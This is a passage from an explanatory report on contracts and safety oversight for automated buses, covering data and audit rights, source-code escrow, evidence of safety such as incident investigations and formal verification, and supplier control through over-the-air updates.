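Even if the ADS were subject data, the licence would belong to the federal government, which may use the software only for its own direct purposes and may not extend the licence to anyone else without the copyright owner's consent. Running a city bus route is not a federal purpose. A separate provision requires the contractor to let FTA make research results public, but it also applies only to data from the contract.

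Everett's clauses do help if a research project is left unfinished, because all data developed under the contract then becomes subject data. The contractor must deliver that data as the federal government directs. The clauses also require the city and the contractor to agree on software licence rights before they sign. An agency that wants to keep using an ADS therefore has to negotiate its own licence, whatever the government receives.

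### Access to data

In 2026 the Federal Transit Administration advised agencies to collect, or have access to, the data they need to oversee the service and its operators, whatever contract they have. It leaves agencies and suppliers to agree on data ownership, access and storage, because it thinks no single model fits every case. Federally funded research is also subject to the transportation department's plan for public access to results. The advice has no legal force, so an agency that signs a contract without a data clause cannot use it to demand recordings later.

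In the National Academies survey, agencies in Fort Worth and Utah wanted the right to keep data from the programs they used, and any work derived from it. According to the study, a contract should also state, where relevant, whether the vendor may keep and market the agency's data after the contract ends. A year of recordings from a difficult route is valuable training material for an ADS supplier, so in exchange for letting the supplier keep them, an agency could ask for a lower price or for the right to give the same recordings to a competing supplier.

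A right to data can be of little use if the clause is vague. After a hard stop like the one in Gothenburg, an agency would need the sensor recordings, the list of detected objects, the planned path, the commands to the brakes and the software version, all with matching times. A supplier could satisfy a clause about "trip data" with a spreadsheet of speeds and stops, or hand over everything in a format that only its own tools can open. The clause should therefore specify the data, the format, a deadline and how long the supplier must keep recordings. It should also cover recordings stored on the bus, which may overwrite most of its camera footage within days.

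### Audit rights

An audit right lets the agency check for itself whether the supplier is doing what it promised. Atlanta's transit agency, MARTA, said in the National Academies survey that it wanted the right "to review prior and root software versions" to make sure it got the correct software. For automated buses, such a right would let the agency compare the software version on each vehicle with the one it had accepted. If four of six buses were running a newer planner, the agency could ask who had approved it.

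An audit clause binds only the companies that sign it. JTA, for example, could have had strong audit rights against its contractor, Balfour Beatty, and still had no access to the records of Oxa, the ADS supplier. The agency can require its contractor to put the same clause in every subcontract, or it can sign a short agreement directly with the ADS supplier. It also needs an auditor who understands what the supplier shows, and the right to bring in an outside expert. Suppliers often object more to the outside expert than to the audit itself, because a consultant who has read their code may later work for a competitor.

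### Trade secrets and public records

Anything an agency obtains through data and audit clauses may become public, and the supplier could then lose its trade secret protection. A private bus company can promise an ADS supplier secrecy, but the National Academies' *Legal Issues and Emerging Technologies* (2022) explains that open-records laws may expose the same material, including tender documents, when a public agency holds it.

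If a resident asks for the recordings and the safety case after a crash, the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. The supplier may argue that the safety case reveals how its sensors fail and which tests it considers sufficient, and that both are trade secrets. Records laws contain exemptions for such material, but the agency first decides whether the supplier's claim is valid, and a court may review that decision. A confidentiality clause helps to show that the supplier tried to keep the information secret, but an agency generally cannot sign away its duties under a records law. According to the National Academies, American courts disagree on whether an agency may make a requester sign an agreement not to distribute the data further.

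A cautious supplier will therefore prefer to show documents on its own premises or by screen sharing, so that the agency keeps no copy. This is a reasonable compromise for source code, which few agency employees could use anyway. It works badly for the safety case and crash data, because without a copy the agency cannot check later whether the supplier changed something. The contract might require the supplier to mark the passages it considers secret and to defend those claims at its own expense. It could also list facts that the supplier may never claim as secret, such as a bus's speed before a crash and the software version it was running.

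### Escrow

With escrow, a neutral agent holds the source code and related materials and releases them to the agency if the supplier stops supporting the software. The agency does not have the materials until then, so the supplier worries less that a public-records request will expose them.

The National Academies advise agencies to sign the escrow agreement before the software licence, while they still have something to bargain with. The agreement should set a date for the deposit, and both sides should choose the agent together, so that the agency does not simply accept the supplier's lawyer. The study suggests that agencies develop a standard list of materials to deposit, audit the agent's storage, and set up a procedure to check that source code updates reach the agent. It also recommends considering a "quick release" clause, under which the supplier cannot block the release but can go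 to court afterwards to try to reverse it.

According to the same study, escrow does not apply to off-the-shelf software. A supplier that sells one ADS to many cities could cite this to refuse escrow. The argument is weak for an ADS, because customers usually do without escrow on the grounds that they can buy a substitute. An agency whose ticketing program loses support can choose another, but it may find no other ADS that works on its buses.

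#### A supplier stops trading

If an agency's ADS supplier stops trading, as Local Motors did, the agency first has to show that a release event has occurred. If the agreement names only insolvency, the agency gets nothing when a solvent supplier leaves the market, as Oxa did. A better definition of a release event includes a failure to provide support for a set period, whatever the cause.

The people winding up the company may object to the release, since the code could be its most valuable asset and a buyer will pay less for it if others have copies. The quick release clause lets the agency obtain the deposit before the dispute is settled. In the United States, bankruptcy law also lets a customer keep its software licence and related escrow rights after the bankrupt company rejects the contract, but it does not require anyone to maintain the software.

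The agency then hires another firm to take over the software. That firm needs permission to copy and change the code, so the licence must cover contractors and allow modification after the code is released. The firm first builds the program from the deposited code and checks that it matches the program on the buses. If the supplier last updated the deposit 14 months ago, the two will not match, and the firm will be repairing a version that the buses no longer run.

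Each part of the deposit has its own use:

| Item in the deposit | What the successor could not do if it were missing |
|---|---|
| Source code | Correct a fault in the planning or braking logic; it could only run the existing program |
| Weights | Make the rebuilt program recognise pedestrians or vehicles without training new networks |
| Maps | Locate the bus on its route without a new survey |
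| Build tools | Turn corrected code into a program that runs on the bus's computer |
| Test suites | Find out quickly whether a repair has brought back an old fault |
| Safety case | Show a regulator which hazards the supplier considered, and why it chose each limit |
| Third-party licences | Lawfully use components that the supplier bought from others, such as an operating system or lidar software |

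The agency should also ask for the training data, so that the networks can be retrained, and for the digital signing keys. The training data may be too large for an ordinary deposit or contain recordings that privacy law protects, so the parties may have to settle for a smaller set from the agency's own route. If the bus's computer accepts only programs that carry the supplier's electronic signature, a successor without the signing keys could not install a repair.

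If the buses braked every cold morning for steam rising from a manhole, the successor could use the full escrow deposit to reproduce the fault in simulation, adjust the object detection and run the old tests. It could then revise the safety case and seek any approval the law requires for the change. A good team that had never seen the code would probably need months. Until then, the agency would need drivers or a replacement service, even if escrow eventually saved its investment in the buses.

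An agency can check whether the escrow deposit is usable before it needs it. If the escrow agent only counts the files, that confirms receipt but not that the software works. For a stricter check, an independent engineer can build the program from the deposit and load it onto one bus at a test site. The agency could make the final payment for the system depend on that test, and repeat the test after major updates. The cost is easier to justify for a fleet of 60 than for two shuttles on a one-year trial, where the agency may do better to use its limited bargaining power to get a perpetual licence and the recordings.

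### When the operating contractor changes or fails

Public agencies regularly put bus operations out to tender, so the contractor may change while the buses and the ADS stay the same. If the outgoing contractor holds the software licence, the new contractor has no right to run the buses autonomously. The agency can avoid this by holding the licence itself and letting its current contractor use it, or by requiring that the licence pass to any contractor it appoints.

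The ADS supplier has to agree to that transfer, because the outgoing contractor's promise cannot bind another company. Suppliers have a legitimate reason to care who runs their system, as a badly trained operator could cause a crash that damages their reputation. They may also want to exclude an operator that owns a competing ADS business. The clause can let the supplier object on grounds of competence by a set deadline, and can rule out a new licence fee. Without a ban on new fees, the supplier could influence the next tender by quoting a high price to every bidder except the current operator.

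If a contractor fails partway through the contract, a step-in right lets the agency, or a company it names, take over the service temporarily. With ordinary buses, this means taking charge of the depot, vehicles and drivers. With automated buses, the agency also needs passwords for the control centre, people trained to supervise the vehicles, and continued support from the ADS supplier. The supplier could lawfully stop work if the failed contractor had not paid its bills. A direct agreement with the supplier can require it to warn the agency before stopping, and to continue if the agency pays from then on.

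The right to take over is much weaker when the ADS supplier fails, because the agency cannot take over the work of engineers who have already left, even if it can take over a control room in a day. A replacement operator may also need a new permit before it carries passengers.

### Help at the end of the contract

Some agencies in the National Academies survey wanted the right to terminate for convenience, which would let them end a contract without proving that the other side had broken it. This protects an agency if its budget falls short or a trial goes poorly. But if the agency has no other software to switch to, ending the contract mainly hurts its own riders.

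An exit clause requires the supplier to help the agency move to another system. The agency could ask for six months of support at a fixed rate, recordings and maps in a format that other suppliers can read, and the specifications of the links to the brakes, steering and control centre. If the supplier fitted its own sensors and computers, the clause should also settle who removes them and who restores the bus to safe manual operation. The parties should agree the price of this help at the start, when the supplier still wants the contract. After that, unpaid money is almost the only leverage the agency has, so it should hold some back until the handover is complete.

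### The Dutch tender

In March 2026 the Netherlands opened a tender in which many of these terms were still negotiable. The Ministry of Infrastructure and Water Management's *Innovation partnership for pre-deployment of autonomous road transport* (2026) invited companies to compete for trials of automated public transport and freight. An innovation partnership is a European procurement procedure for developing something not yet on the market. The ministry meets selected bidders individually and negotiates with them before they submit binding offers.

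The Ministry of Infrastructure and Water Management's *Call for a Request to Participate* (2026) sets aside €20 million of a €35 million programme to co-finance trials that run until 2029, though the ministry has not promised to spend it all. A bidder for public transport must guarantee at least two automated buses or shuttles within two years of winning, in a document signed by the manufacturer or reseller. Pledging more vehicles earns ranking points, but the ministry excludes a bidder that later lowers its number. Bidders must also promise to keep the necessary skills and resources for the whole term, but the entry rules do not require a separate guarantee that someone will support the driving software.

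A winning bidder needs the ministry's approval to change subcontractors during the trial. The ministry can therefore reject an unsuitable new ADS supplier, though it cannot make the old one stay. According to the Ministry of Infrastructure and Water Management's *Questions and Answers TN-577208/OJ S 54/2026* (2026), a technology company that joins a bidding consortium becomes liable for all of the consortium's obligations, including ones outside its expertise, while a subcontractor does not. An ADS supplier will usually prefer to be a subcontractor, which would leave the ministry about as contractually removed from the software as JTA was.

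Bidders asked the Ministry of Infrastructure and Water Management to confirm that they would keep their existing technology. The ministry replied that the copyright rule in the call did not transfer their intellectual property, and that later contract documents would deal with both existing and new technology. It expected the talks to focus on what the parties develop during the trials. The winners will therefore almost certainly keep their existing source code, while rights to new results are negotiable. The ministry's *Summary Exploratory Discussions Innovation Assignments for Autonomous Vehicles in Public Transport* reports that some of the people interviewed before the tender wanted contracts to settle intellectual property, data ownership, data sharing with research institutions and the publication of publicly funded results. Several advised using more than one supplier to avoid depending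 on a single company.

The call also discourages bidders from claiming too much as confidential. They must identify the particular information they consider confidential and may not label a whole presentation. The ministry can warn a bidder that marks too much, then remove it from the tender and withhold its €10,000 participation payment. There is no fixed threshold, so bidders have to trust the ministry's judgement, but the rule makes them justify secrecy while they can still lose their place in the tender and the payment.

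Binding offers were due on 25 September 2026, and in May the Ministry of Infrastructure and Water Management (2026) expected to choose the winners before the end of the year. In October, Dagblad010's *Staatssecretaris Annet Bertram zet in op zelfrijdende bussen* (2026) reported that the cabinet was funding three trials of self-driving buses, but it did not name the tender. The ministry and the winners may have agreed on terms by now.

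The call lists termination for convenience and the transition into and out of each trial as topics for the talks. The exit terms will matter because the contract with the Ministry of Infrastructure and Water Management ends automatically with the trial, and regional transport authorities will probably be the ones to buy any service that follows. Some regional bus contracts also expire before 2030. When a bidder asked what would happen to a trial if its operator's contract expired, the ministry left the bidders to find an arrangement. Unless the new contracts let the ministry transfer its data and licence rights, a regional authority that wants to keep the buses running in 2030 will have to negotiate with the ADS supplier from the beginning.

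## What can an agency check about safety with and without the source code?

A US transit agency must manage the risks of its service whether or not it can read the software that drives its buses. Federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require it to have a safety plan. The agency must identify hazards, estimate how likely and how severe their consequences are, and find ways to reduce the risks. It must then monitor whether the remedies work and investigate the causes of safety events. A named executive can delegate these tasks but remains accountable for the result.

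The rule does not mention automated vehicles, but FTA expects agencies to apply the rule's principles to them and to identify the risks of automation before service begins. FTA acknowledges that no technical standards exist for automated buses and shuttles, although an industry group, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, has published best practices. *Strategic Transit Automation Research Plan 2.0* (Torng, Mortensen and colleagues, 2024) schedules work on testing standards up to 2028 and reports that agencies still lack enough performance data to make informed decisions.

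Under the federal rule, an agency that runs a rail system or more than 100 vehicles at peak times must assess any change that may affect safety, which would presumably include a major software update. Small bus agencies are exempt. A town with two automated shuttles may therefore have no federal duty to evaluate a new software version before carrying passengers with it, though it must still investigate if something goes wrong.

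### A sudden stop in Columbus

An incident in Columbus, Ohio, shows which of these steps depend on the supplier. In February 2020, after carrying out 115 tests and tabletop exercises, the city's transport technology programme, Smart Columbus, launched two EasyMile shuttles in the Linden neighbourhood. According to Smart Columbus' *Connected Electric Autonomous Vehicles (CEAV)* (2024), one shuttle was travelling at 7.1 mph on 20 February when it stopped suddenly, and a passenger slipped from her seat to the floor. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) then suspended passenger service on 16 EasyMile shuttles in 10 states.

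The shuttle had been pulling away from a stop, according to Smart Cities Dive (2020). EasyMile examined it and found that its steering had deviated slightly from what the program expected. The program constantly checks the vehicle against a set of rules, which EasyMile calls the safety chain, and brakes if the vehicle violates one. EasyMile then changed the rules to make sudden stops less frequent, within what Smart Columbus describes as established safety limits.

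The city convened an independent panel of operational, technical and project management experts. After the panel's review, the city added signs, operator training and vehicle tests, and changed how staff handle a shuttle after an incident. EasyMile's plan for NHTSA added seat belts and an audio warning. These were sensible measures that did not require anyone to understand the software.

The steering rule was harder for the city to judge. A looser limit probably means fewer unnecessary stops, but it could also let a real steering fault get worse before the shuttle reacts. Smart Columbus's public account includes neither the old limit nor the new one. To assess the change, the city would have needed both limits, the commanded and measured steering angles, and a record of how often similar deviations occurred on normal trips. EasyMile could have supplied all of these without revealing source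 code.

The table applies each step of the safety plan to the hazard of a sudden stop.

| Step | What the agency can find out for itself | What it needs from the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the hazard | Passengers may fall when the bus brakes hard | Which internal conditions trigger braking |
| Estimate likelihood | How often a recorder fitted by the agency registers a hard stop | How often the ADS came close to stopping on other trips |
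| Estimate severity | How many passengers stand, and what injuries falls cause | The hardest braking the program can command |
| Reduce the risk | Whether seat belts, signs or lower speeds are practical | Whether a rule can safely be relaxed |
| Monitor the remedy | Whether hard stops become rarer | Whether the ADS now reacts later to real faults |
| Investigate the cause | Time, place, weather and witness accounts | Sensor data, detected objects and the rule that triggered the stop |

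### Comparing the evidence

Most evidence about an ADS does not require source code. The various kinds differ in the faults they can expose:

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Source code needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-code review | Errors in fixed rules, missing checks, unsafe responses to a failed sensor | Objects that a neural network fails to recognise | Yes |
| Safety case | The hazards the supplier considered and its assumptions about the route and staff | Hazards nobody thought of, or unfavourable results left out | No |
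| Scenario tests | How the bus handles a chosen situation, such as a child stepping out | Situations nobody tested | No |
| Simulation | Behaviour in thousands of variations, including dangerous ones | Effects the simulator reproduces badly, such as glare or spray | No, but it needs a copy of the program that can run |
| Driving logs | Near misses, hard braking and takeovers in daily service | Rare events, and undetected objects if nobody kept the raw sensor data | No |
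| Incident reports | What went wrong and how people responded | Near misses that nobody reported | No |
| Outside audit | Whether the supplier follows its own procedures | Anything outside the auditor's brief | Depends on the brief |
| Penetration test, an authorised attempt to break in | Weak passwords, exposed connections, ways to send false commands | Driving errors that involve no attacker | No, but it helps |

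An agency should usually start with the safety case, because it shows what the other evidence is supposed to prove. In it, the supplier might claim that the bus will stop for a pedestrian on the crossing outside a library. The supplier then divides this claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. The smaller claims might be that the ADS detects the pedestrian in rain, brakes in time and copes with a failed camera.

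An engineer at the agency can check some of those claims with a pocket calculator. The distance at which the bus must detect the pedestrian is

D = vt + v² / (2b) + g,

where v is the speed, t the delay before braking, b the braking rate and g the gap the bus must leave. With a delay of half a second, gentle braking at 1.5 m/s² and a 5-metre gap, the bus needs about 18 metres at 20 km/h and 32 metres at 30 km/h. If the supplier's tests show reliable detection up to only 25 metres in heavy rain, the evidence supports a gentle stop at 20 km/h but not at 30. At the higher speed, the bus could still stop by braking harder, at the risk of throwing standing passengers off their feet.

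The engineer should also look for claims that rely on people. If the supplier argues that an attendant will take over when a sensor fails, the agency needs a new argument before it removes the attendant.

The agency can test some claims with scenarios that it chooses and does not disclose in advance, so that the supplier cannot tune the system to them. Simulation lets it try many more variations. Smart Columbus' *Linden Residential Area CEAV Simulation Evaluation* (2020) describes models of the Linden route in two open-source simulators and one commercial simulator, designed to test a shuttle's operation before it runs on the street. Such a model can test only the driving software connected to it, so to test a supplier's ADS, an agency needs a machine-readable copy of that software or the supplier's onboard computer.

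Evidence from other agencies is useful because it is independent of the supplier's marketing. FTA's *Considerations for Partnering on Emerging Public Transportation Technology Projects* calls agencies that have already run a pilot the best source on what it is like in practice. It gives the example of a shuttle with a nominal top speed of 25 mph that might reach only 10 or 11 mph in service. Experience elsewhere can also point to a remedy outside the software. USDOT's *Provide Careful Landscaping Maintenance along Automated Shuttle Routes* (2022) reports from Columbus that roadside plants can cause problems for sensors, and a city can trim them without access to the source code.

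Security tests check how well a system resists attack, so even a perfect result would not show how well a vehicle detects cyclists. JTA says it works with federal agencies and industry experts on regular penetration tests and third-party audits of its NAVI service in Jacksonville. Its summary omits the results, so outsiders cannot tell whether the testers attacked the driving software or only the network around it.

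### What 61,000 miles can prove

NAVI drove 61,000 autonomous miles in its first year without a safety incident caused by the ADS, as Metro Magazine's *Florida's JTA Marks One Year NAVI Anniversary* (2026) also reported. This record is encouraging, but the distance is too short to establish that serious incidents are rare.

Suppose the ADS causes incidents independently of one another, at a constant rate of r per mile. The probability of none in n miles is

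P = e^(−rn).

To find the highest rate that is still plausible, statisticians commonly set this probability to 5 percent. This gives

r = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n,

which is why they call it the rule of three. For 61,000 miles, the result is about 0.00005 incidents per mile, or one every 20,000 miles. This is the 95 percent upper bound. It is not an estimate of how often the vans will have an incident, and the true rate may be much lower. But an ADS that caused an incident every 20,000 miles would still have one chance in twenty of completing a year like NAVI's without any. With an average of one incident every 61,000 miles, the chance of a clean year would be 37 percent.

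Stronger safety claims soon require impractical distances. If JTA's ordinary buses had one comparable incident every 100,000 miles, the vans would need to drive 300,000 miles without an incident to show with the same confidence that they were no worse, which would take about five years at NAVI's pace. Showing a rate below one incident per million miles would take 49 years.

The calculation also depends on who decides which incidents the ADS caused. If reviewers attributed one incident in the first year to the software, the upper bound would rise to one every 13,000 miles. JTA would want to know who classified each event, and whether that person worked for the supplier or the operator.

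The attendant matters even more, because one rode on every van and the 61,000 miles therefore measure the combined performance of the software and a person who could take over. If attendants took over 200 times, and replaying each event in simulation showed that the van would have collided in five of them without help, the ADS alone would have had about one collision every 12,000 miles. The 200 takeovers and five collisions are invented, but an agency needs the real figures before it runs vans without attendants.

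The agency should also record which software version drove each mile. If the supplier installed a substantially new version halfway through the year, only about 30,000 miles would count directly for the version now in use, and the bound would be one incident every 10,000 miles. Miles driven on earlier versions are still relevant if little has changed, but someone has to justify including them.

Serious incidents are rare, so an agency learns faster from events that happen every week. It can track whether hard stops, close passes and late detections per thousand miles become less frequent. It can also break down the mileage by situation, since a year on one 3.5-mile loop could include thousands of uneventful trips past the same buildings but very few encounters with a wheelchair user in the road after dark. Closed-course tests and simulation would have to cover such encounters.

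### Whose data explain a crash?

An agency that has logs still depends on whoever recorded them. On 8 November 2017, a truck backing into an alley struck a Navya shuttle in Las Vegas on the shuttle's first day with passengers. Nobody was hurt. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, took much of its account of the shuttle's behaviour from Navya's own incident report. The NTSB's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle* relies on that report for its statements that the sensors detected the truck at 45 metres, that the shuttle began to slow at 30 metres, and that it stopped 11 seconds before the collision.

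The NTSB could check Navya's account against other recordings. The shuttle's cameras had stored images, and Keolis, the shuttle's operator, had fitted a separate recorder to the windscreen. The investigators concluded that the images confirmed Navya's report.

Keolis's recorder was the only one of these devices that did not belong to the shuttle's own system. It started when the attendant struck the window to get the truck driver's attention, and its video begins about six seconds before the impact. By Navya's timing, the shuttle had already been stationary for five seconds. The video is therefore good evidence of the collision, but it does not show when the shuttle first detected the truck.

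The NTSB gives the lidars' range as 40 metres under ideal conditions, but Navya reported that the shuttle detected the truck at 45 metres. The cameras may have detected the truck first, or the stated range may have been conservative. The raw lidar data and the list of detected objects could resolve the discrepancy. The discrepancy did not affect the NTSB's findings, because the shuttle had stopped and the truck kept moving towards it.

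The NTSB attributed the collision to the truck driver's manoeuvre and his expectation that the shuttle would stop far enough away. It also found that the attendant was not in a position to take manual control because the hand-held controller was in an enclosed storage space. Keolis then told attendants to keep the controller available throughout each trip. The investigators reached these conclusions through interviews, inspections and video. In Columbus, where the trigger was inside the control system, outsiders had to rely much more on the supplier.

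An agency can reduce this dependence by fitting its own cameras, accelerometer and satellite receiver, and running them for the whole trip. They would show when a bus started to brake and what was in front of it. They could not show whether the ADS mistook a plastic bag for a child, so the agency would still need the supplier's list of detected objects. The agency should also copy the data from the bus promptly. The Las Vegas shuttle could store at least 12 hours of data, which may have covered little more than a day's service.

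### Reading the code

A code reviewer can find some faults that might not appear in years of driving. For example, the Waterloo shuttle's braking formula, a = −v² / (2(d − d_min)), works only while the distance to the obstacle, d, is greater than the minimum gap, d_min. If the two are equal, the program has to divide by zero. If d is smaller than d_min, the result is positive, which means accelerating instead of braking. At 20 km/h, with a minimum gap of 5 metres and a person 4 metres ahead, the formula gives an acceleration of about 15 m/s² towards the person.

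The Waterloo software presumably handles an obstacle inside the minimum gap as a separate case. A reviewer would look for the code that does this and check that it works when the bus is turning or pulling out. A scenario test could also expose a fault in that code, but only if the test placed an obstacle inside the minimum gap.

With the source code, a reviewer can also check details that a safety case may omit, such as how old a lidar reading can be before the program discards it, and what happens if two sensors disagree or the clock jumps by a second. The reviewer can then compare these details with the supplier's documents. The review is useful only if the agency also confirms that the program installed on its buses was built from the reviewed code.

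A reviewer can learn much less about a neural network's behaviour by reading the source code. The code shows how the program prepares the camera image and what confidence level the program requires before it accepts a detection. If the program ignores anything below 60 percent confidence, the reviewer can ask why. But the code contains no rules for recognising, for example, a person with an umbrella, so reading it won't show whether the network would detect one.

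The agency would learn more by running the network on labelled recordings from its own streets. If the network detected all 3,000 pedestrians in a suitable sample, the agency could use the rule of three to estimate that the miss rate is below about one in 1,000. The estimate applies only to similar pedestrians and conditions, and only if the supplier did not train the network on the same images. For this part of the ADS, good test data is more useful to an agency than the source code.

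### How Paris verifies train-control software

RATP, the state-owned company that runs the Paris metro, goes much further than reading suppliers' train-control code and tries to prove mathematically that the programs cannot do certain dangerous things. *HLL Tutorial by RATP* (Blanc and Ordioni, 2019) describes an in-house laboratory of about 25 people that examines safety-critical software after the supplier has validated it and before the system carries passengers. *B-PERFect* confirms that RATP makes such an independent assessment of every safety-critical railway system on its network.

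The practice began in the 1980s, when RATP was preparing SACEM, its first computerised train-protection system, for a suburban line. The software had passed its validation tests, but trials on site revealed unsafe behaviour. Specialists then described the code mathematically and, by Blanc and Ordioni's count, found more than ten unsafe scenarios, which the team corrected before the system entered service in 1989. In *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP*, Bonvoisin (2016) reported that nobody had detected unsafe behaviour in the 26 years since.

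For the driverless line 14, RATP required its supplier to use the B method, in which engineers write a mathematical specification and prove that each more detailed version, down to the code, still satisfies it. But few suppliers worked this way, and European rules on fair competition stopped RATP from insisting on the method in later tenders. RATP therefore developed PERF, a technique it can apply to finished software however the supplier wrote it.

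PERF translates the supplier's source code into a mathematical model. RATP's engineers add the safety properties they want to prove and their assumptions about the trains and track. A proof program then shows that a property always holds, finds a sequence of inputs that violates it, or fails to reach an answer.

The proof has two steps. Let P be the property, S the current state of the program and S′ the state after the next cycle. The proof must show that P holds at the start, and that whenever P holds in S, it also holds in S′:

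Initial(S) ⇒ P(S)

P(S) and Next(S, S′) ⇒ P(S′).

Blanc and Ordioni use the example of a counter that runs from 0 to 10 and then returns to 0. The property to prove is that the counter never leaves this range. It starts at 0, and each step either adds one to a number below 10 or returns the counter from 10 to 0, so it stays in the range however long the program runs. A test could confirm this only for the number of cycles someone had time to watch. A railway version of such a property is that the program never marks a section of track as free while a train is recorded there.

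Real programs need many such proofs. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (2020) describes a train-protection program with more than 300,000 lines of code and 23,000 statements to prove. Software proved 83 percent of them automatically, and the remaining 3,900 or so needed an engineer's help.

Bonvoisin writes that every use of PERF had revealed unsafe bugs that earlier validation had missed. The claim deserves some caution because he headed the RATP division for system safety and reliability and doesn't say how many bugs there were or how severe they were, but it agrees with what happened on SACEM. He says a first PERF assessment costs about as much as a conventional one, with large savings when the supplier later changes the software. For rail more generally, *Software is infrastructure* (2025) cites a European project that forecast benefits of about five times the cost of such methods.

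#### Why the method does not transfer easily to buses

A metro line has a known number of track sections and switches, and its control software receives defined messages about them. Engineers can write the main dangers, such as two trains in the same section, as formulas. Trains on a separate track do not have to recognise cyclists. The proof still depends on assumptions about the equipment, and Blanc and Ordioni warn engineers to watch for hidden ones, but the list of things to consider is manageable.

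An automated bus uses camera images and laser points to list the objects around it, on streets where almost anything may appear. An engineer could prove that the bus brakes whenever this list contains a pedestrian within stopping distance. But nobody has a formula for what pedestrians look like to a camera, which the engineer would need to prove that the list contains every pedestrian.

Proof could still be useful for the fixed rules in an ADS. The Karlsruhe researchers' guard programs, which brake when a planned path violates a constraint, are good candidates. So is the code that turns driving commands into messages for the brakes. An agency could ask for proof of those parts and rely on tests for perception, since a perception error can make a braking rule useless even if the rule has been proved correct.

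### The suppliers' case for secrecy

ADS suppliers have good reasons to keep their source code secret. An attacker with a copy could search it for ways to interfere with a moving bus, and a competitor could use it to save years of work. Suppliers can also argue that a specialist who has assessed several driving systems will find more faults than an agency employee with no such experience.

Security is a strong reason not to publish the code, but an agency can inspect the code without publishing it. For example, a reviewer could read it on the supplier's premises and take no copy away. The supplier also cannot rely on secrecy for protection, because attackers can probe a bus and its network connections without the code. Security may justify withholding the details of an unrepaired weakness, but it is a poor reason to withhold steering limits or records of past hard stops.

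Competition is a better reason for withholding software, especially the weights, since a rival that copied them would have a working detector without having trained it. But RATP has analysed software from several train-control companies in Paris, which also compete with one another. RATP is a very large customer with decades of work to offer, though, and an ADS supplier might turn down a city that wanted the same access for two shuttles.

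RATP also got proof without doing the analysis itself. It gave a proof tool to two suppliers, Ansaldo and Thales, which used it to validate their own products without changing how they developed them. A transit agency could do something similar with tests by having an outside laboratory keep a secret set of recordings from the bus route. The supplier would run its detector on them under supervision, and the agency would learn which pedestrians the detector missed without the supplier having to hand over its code or weights.

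The argument for outside assessors is mostly right, at least for small agencies. Even RATP works with specialist firms. But the assessor needs access to what the supplier will not show the agency. The assessor should also answer to the agency, because a supplier that hires the assessor can decide what to examine and which findings to pass on. FTA notes that suppliers in pilot projects have a natural interest in playing down the limitations that agencies want to discover.

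Access can be a problem even for an expert customer. RATP's OCTYS train-control system combines interchangeable equipment from different suppliers. According to Bonvoisin, this design, together with questions of industrial ownership, made it very difficult to guarantee that the safety demonstration was complete. An automated bus also combines products from several companies, so an assessor who is allowed to examine only the ADS cannot tell whether the brakes will respond to it as its developers expected.

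## Can the supplier change or stop the vehicles without the agency's consent?

The supplier is usually able to install new software without the agency's consent, because it holds the digital keys and runs the server that sends out updates. The agency then has to rely on its contract to require consent, unless a control on the bus or at the depot also blocks updates it has not approved. Its tests and safety case apply only to the software version that was on the bus at the time, so after an overnight update the agency may be running a bus it has never assessed.

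### How an update reaches a bus

An over-the-air update is a software change sent to a vehicle by mobile network. The supplier's engineers build the new version, test it, and pack it into a file, with new weights or maps if those have changed. They then sign the file. A computer calculates a short fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and combines it with a private key that only the supplier has:

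h = H(file)

s = Sign(private key, h).

The bus stores the matching public key. After downloading the file, its computer recalculates the hash and uses the key to check whether the signature s matches it. If anyone has altered a single character on the way, the check fails and the bus rejects the file.

A valid signature proves who released the update file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the update is safe, because a badly tested version from the supplier also passes the check.

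A well-designed vehicle also checks that the update matches its model and sensors, that it is newer than the installed version, and that the bus is parked. It writes the new program to an unused part of its memory without overwriting the old one, then switches over at the next start. If the new version fails to start, the bus returns to the old one. All of this can happen at night without anyone at the depot noticing.

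An agency could intervene at several points. The simplest is the update server, where the supplier can agree to release nothing until the agency approves it, though the supplier runs the server and could override the setting. An agency can also put its own firewall between the bus and the mobile network to hold back incoming files. This does not depend on the supplier's cooperation. However, the files are normally encrypted, so the agency can see that an update has arrived but not what it does.

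Under the strongest arrangement, the bus installs a file only if both the supplier and the agency have digitally signed it, so neither can change the software alone. The supplier has to build this in before delivery, and the agency has to keep its key safe, because without it nobody can install a repair. A cheaper alternative is to switch off wireless installation and have a technician install software by cable in the workshop.

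None of these helps much if the contract defines an update too narrowly. A supplier can alter how a bus drives by changing a speed limit on the map or a setting on the server, without sending a new program.

### What a supplier can do from a distance

The most common use of remote access is to change the bus's behaviour, often with good intentions. EasyMile, for example, loosened a steering rule after the fall in Columbus to spare passengers sudden stops. But even an improvement can cause trouble for the agency. If a new version waits ten seconds longer at each of 12 crossings, a 20-minute loop takes 22 minutes, and two buses can no longer keep a ten-minute timetable.

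A supplier can also stop its buses from using a particular route or running in certain conditions. After a crash in another city, it might bar all its buses from running in snow or turning across tram tracks. The buses still work, but the agency cannot offer the service it advertised. The supplier may well be right, since it knows about failures elsewhere that the agency has never heard of. The agency needs to be told the reason, with enough warning to find drivers.

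Disabling a vehicle is more drastic, though there are legitimate reasons for it, such as theft or an intruder in the control system. When a bus with a driver loses power, the driver can usually still steer it to the kerb. A driverless bus has to pull over by itself, so a contract could forbid the supplier to stop a moving bus except through the ADS's procedure for pulling over.

Finally, the supplier can let a licence or a cloud service end. It doesn't have to send a command, because the software can then no longer renew its authorisation or fetch its maps. In Jacksonville, JTA planned for manual driving because Oxa's support was coming to an end. An agency can test its exposure by keeping one bus offline for a week, without passengers, and noting which functions fail. A bus like the one in Stavanger, which needs permission from a control centre to overtake, could not stay offline for long.

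### Two buses in a Norwegian mine

In the summer of 2025, Ruter, the public transport authority for Oslo and Akershus county, tested how much remote access manufacturers have to electric buses. The test took place in a disused mine west of Oslo, according to *Norske forskere kørte en kinesisk elbus ind i en nedlagt mine* (Hemmer-Hansen, 2026). The rock kept out external signals (Fortune, 2025). Ruter compared a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong with a three-year-old bus from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. Both were designed for human drivers.

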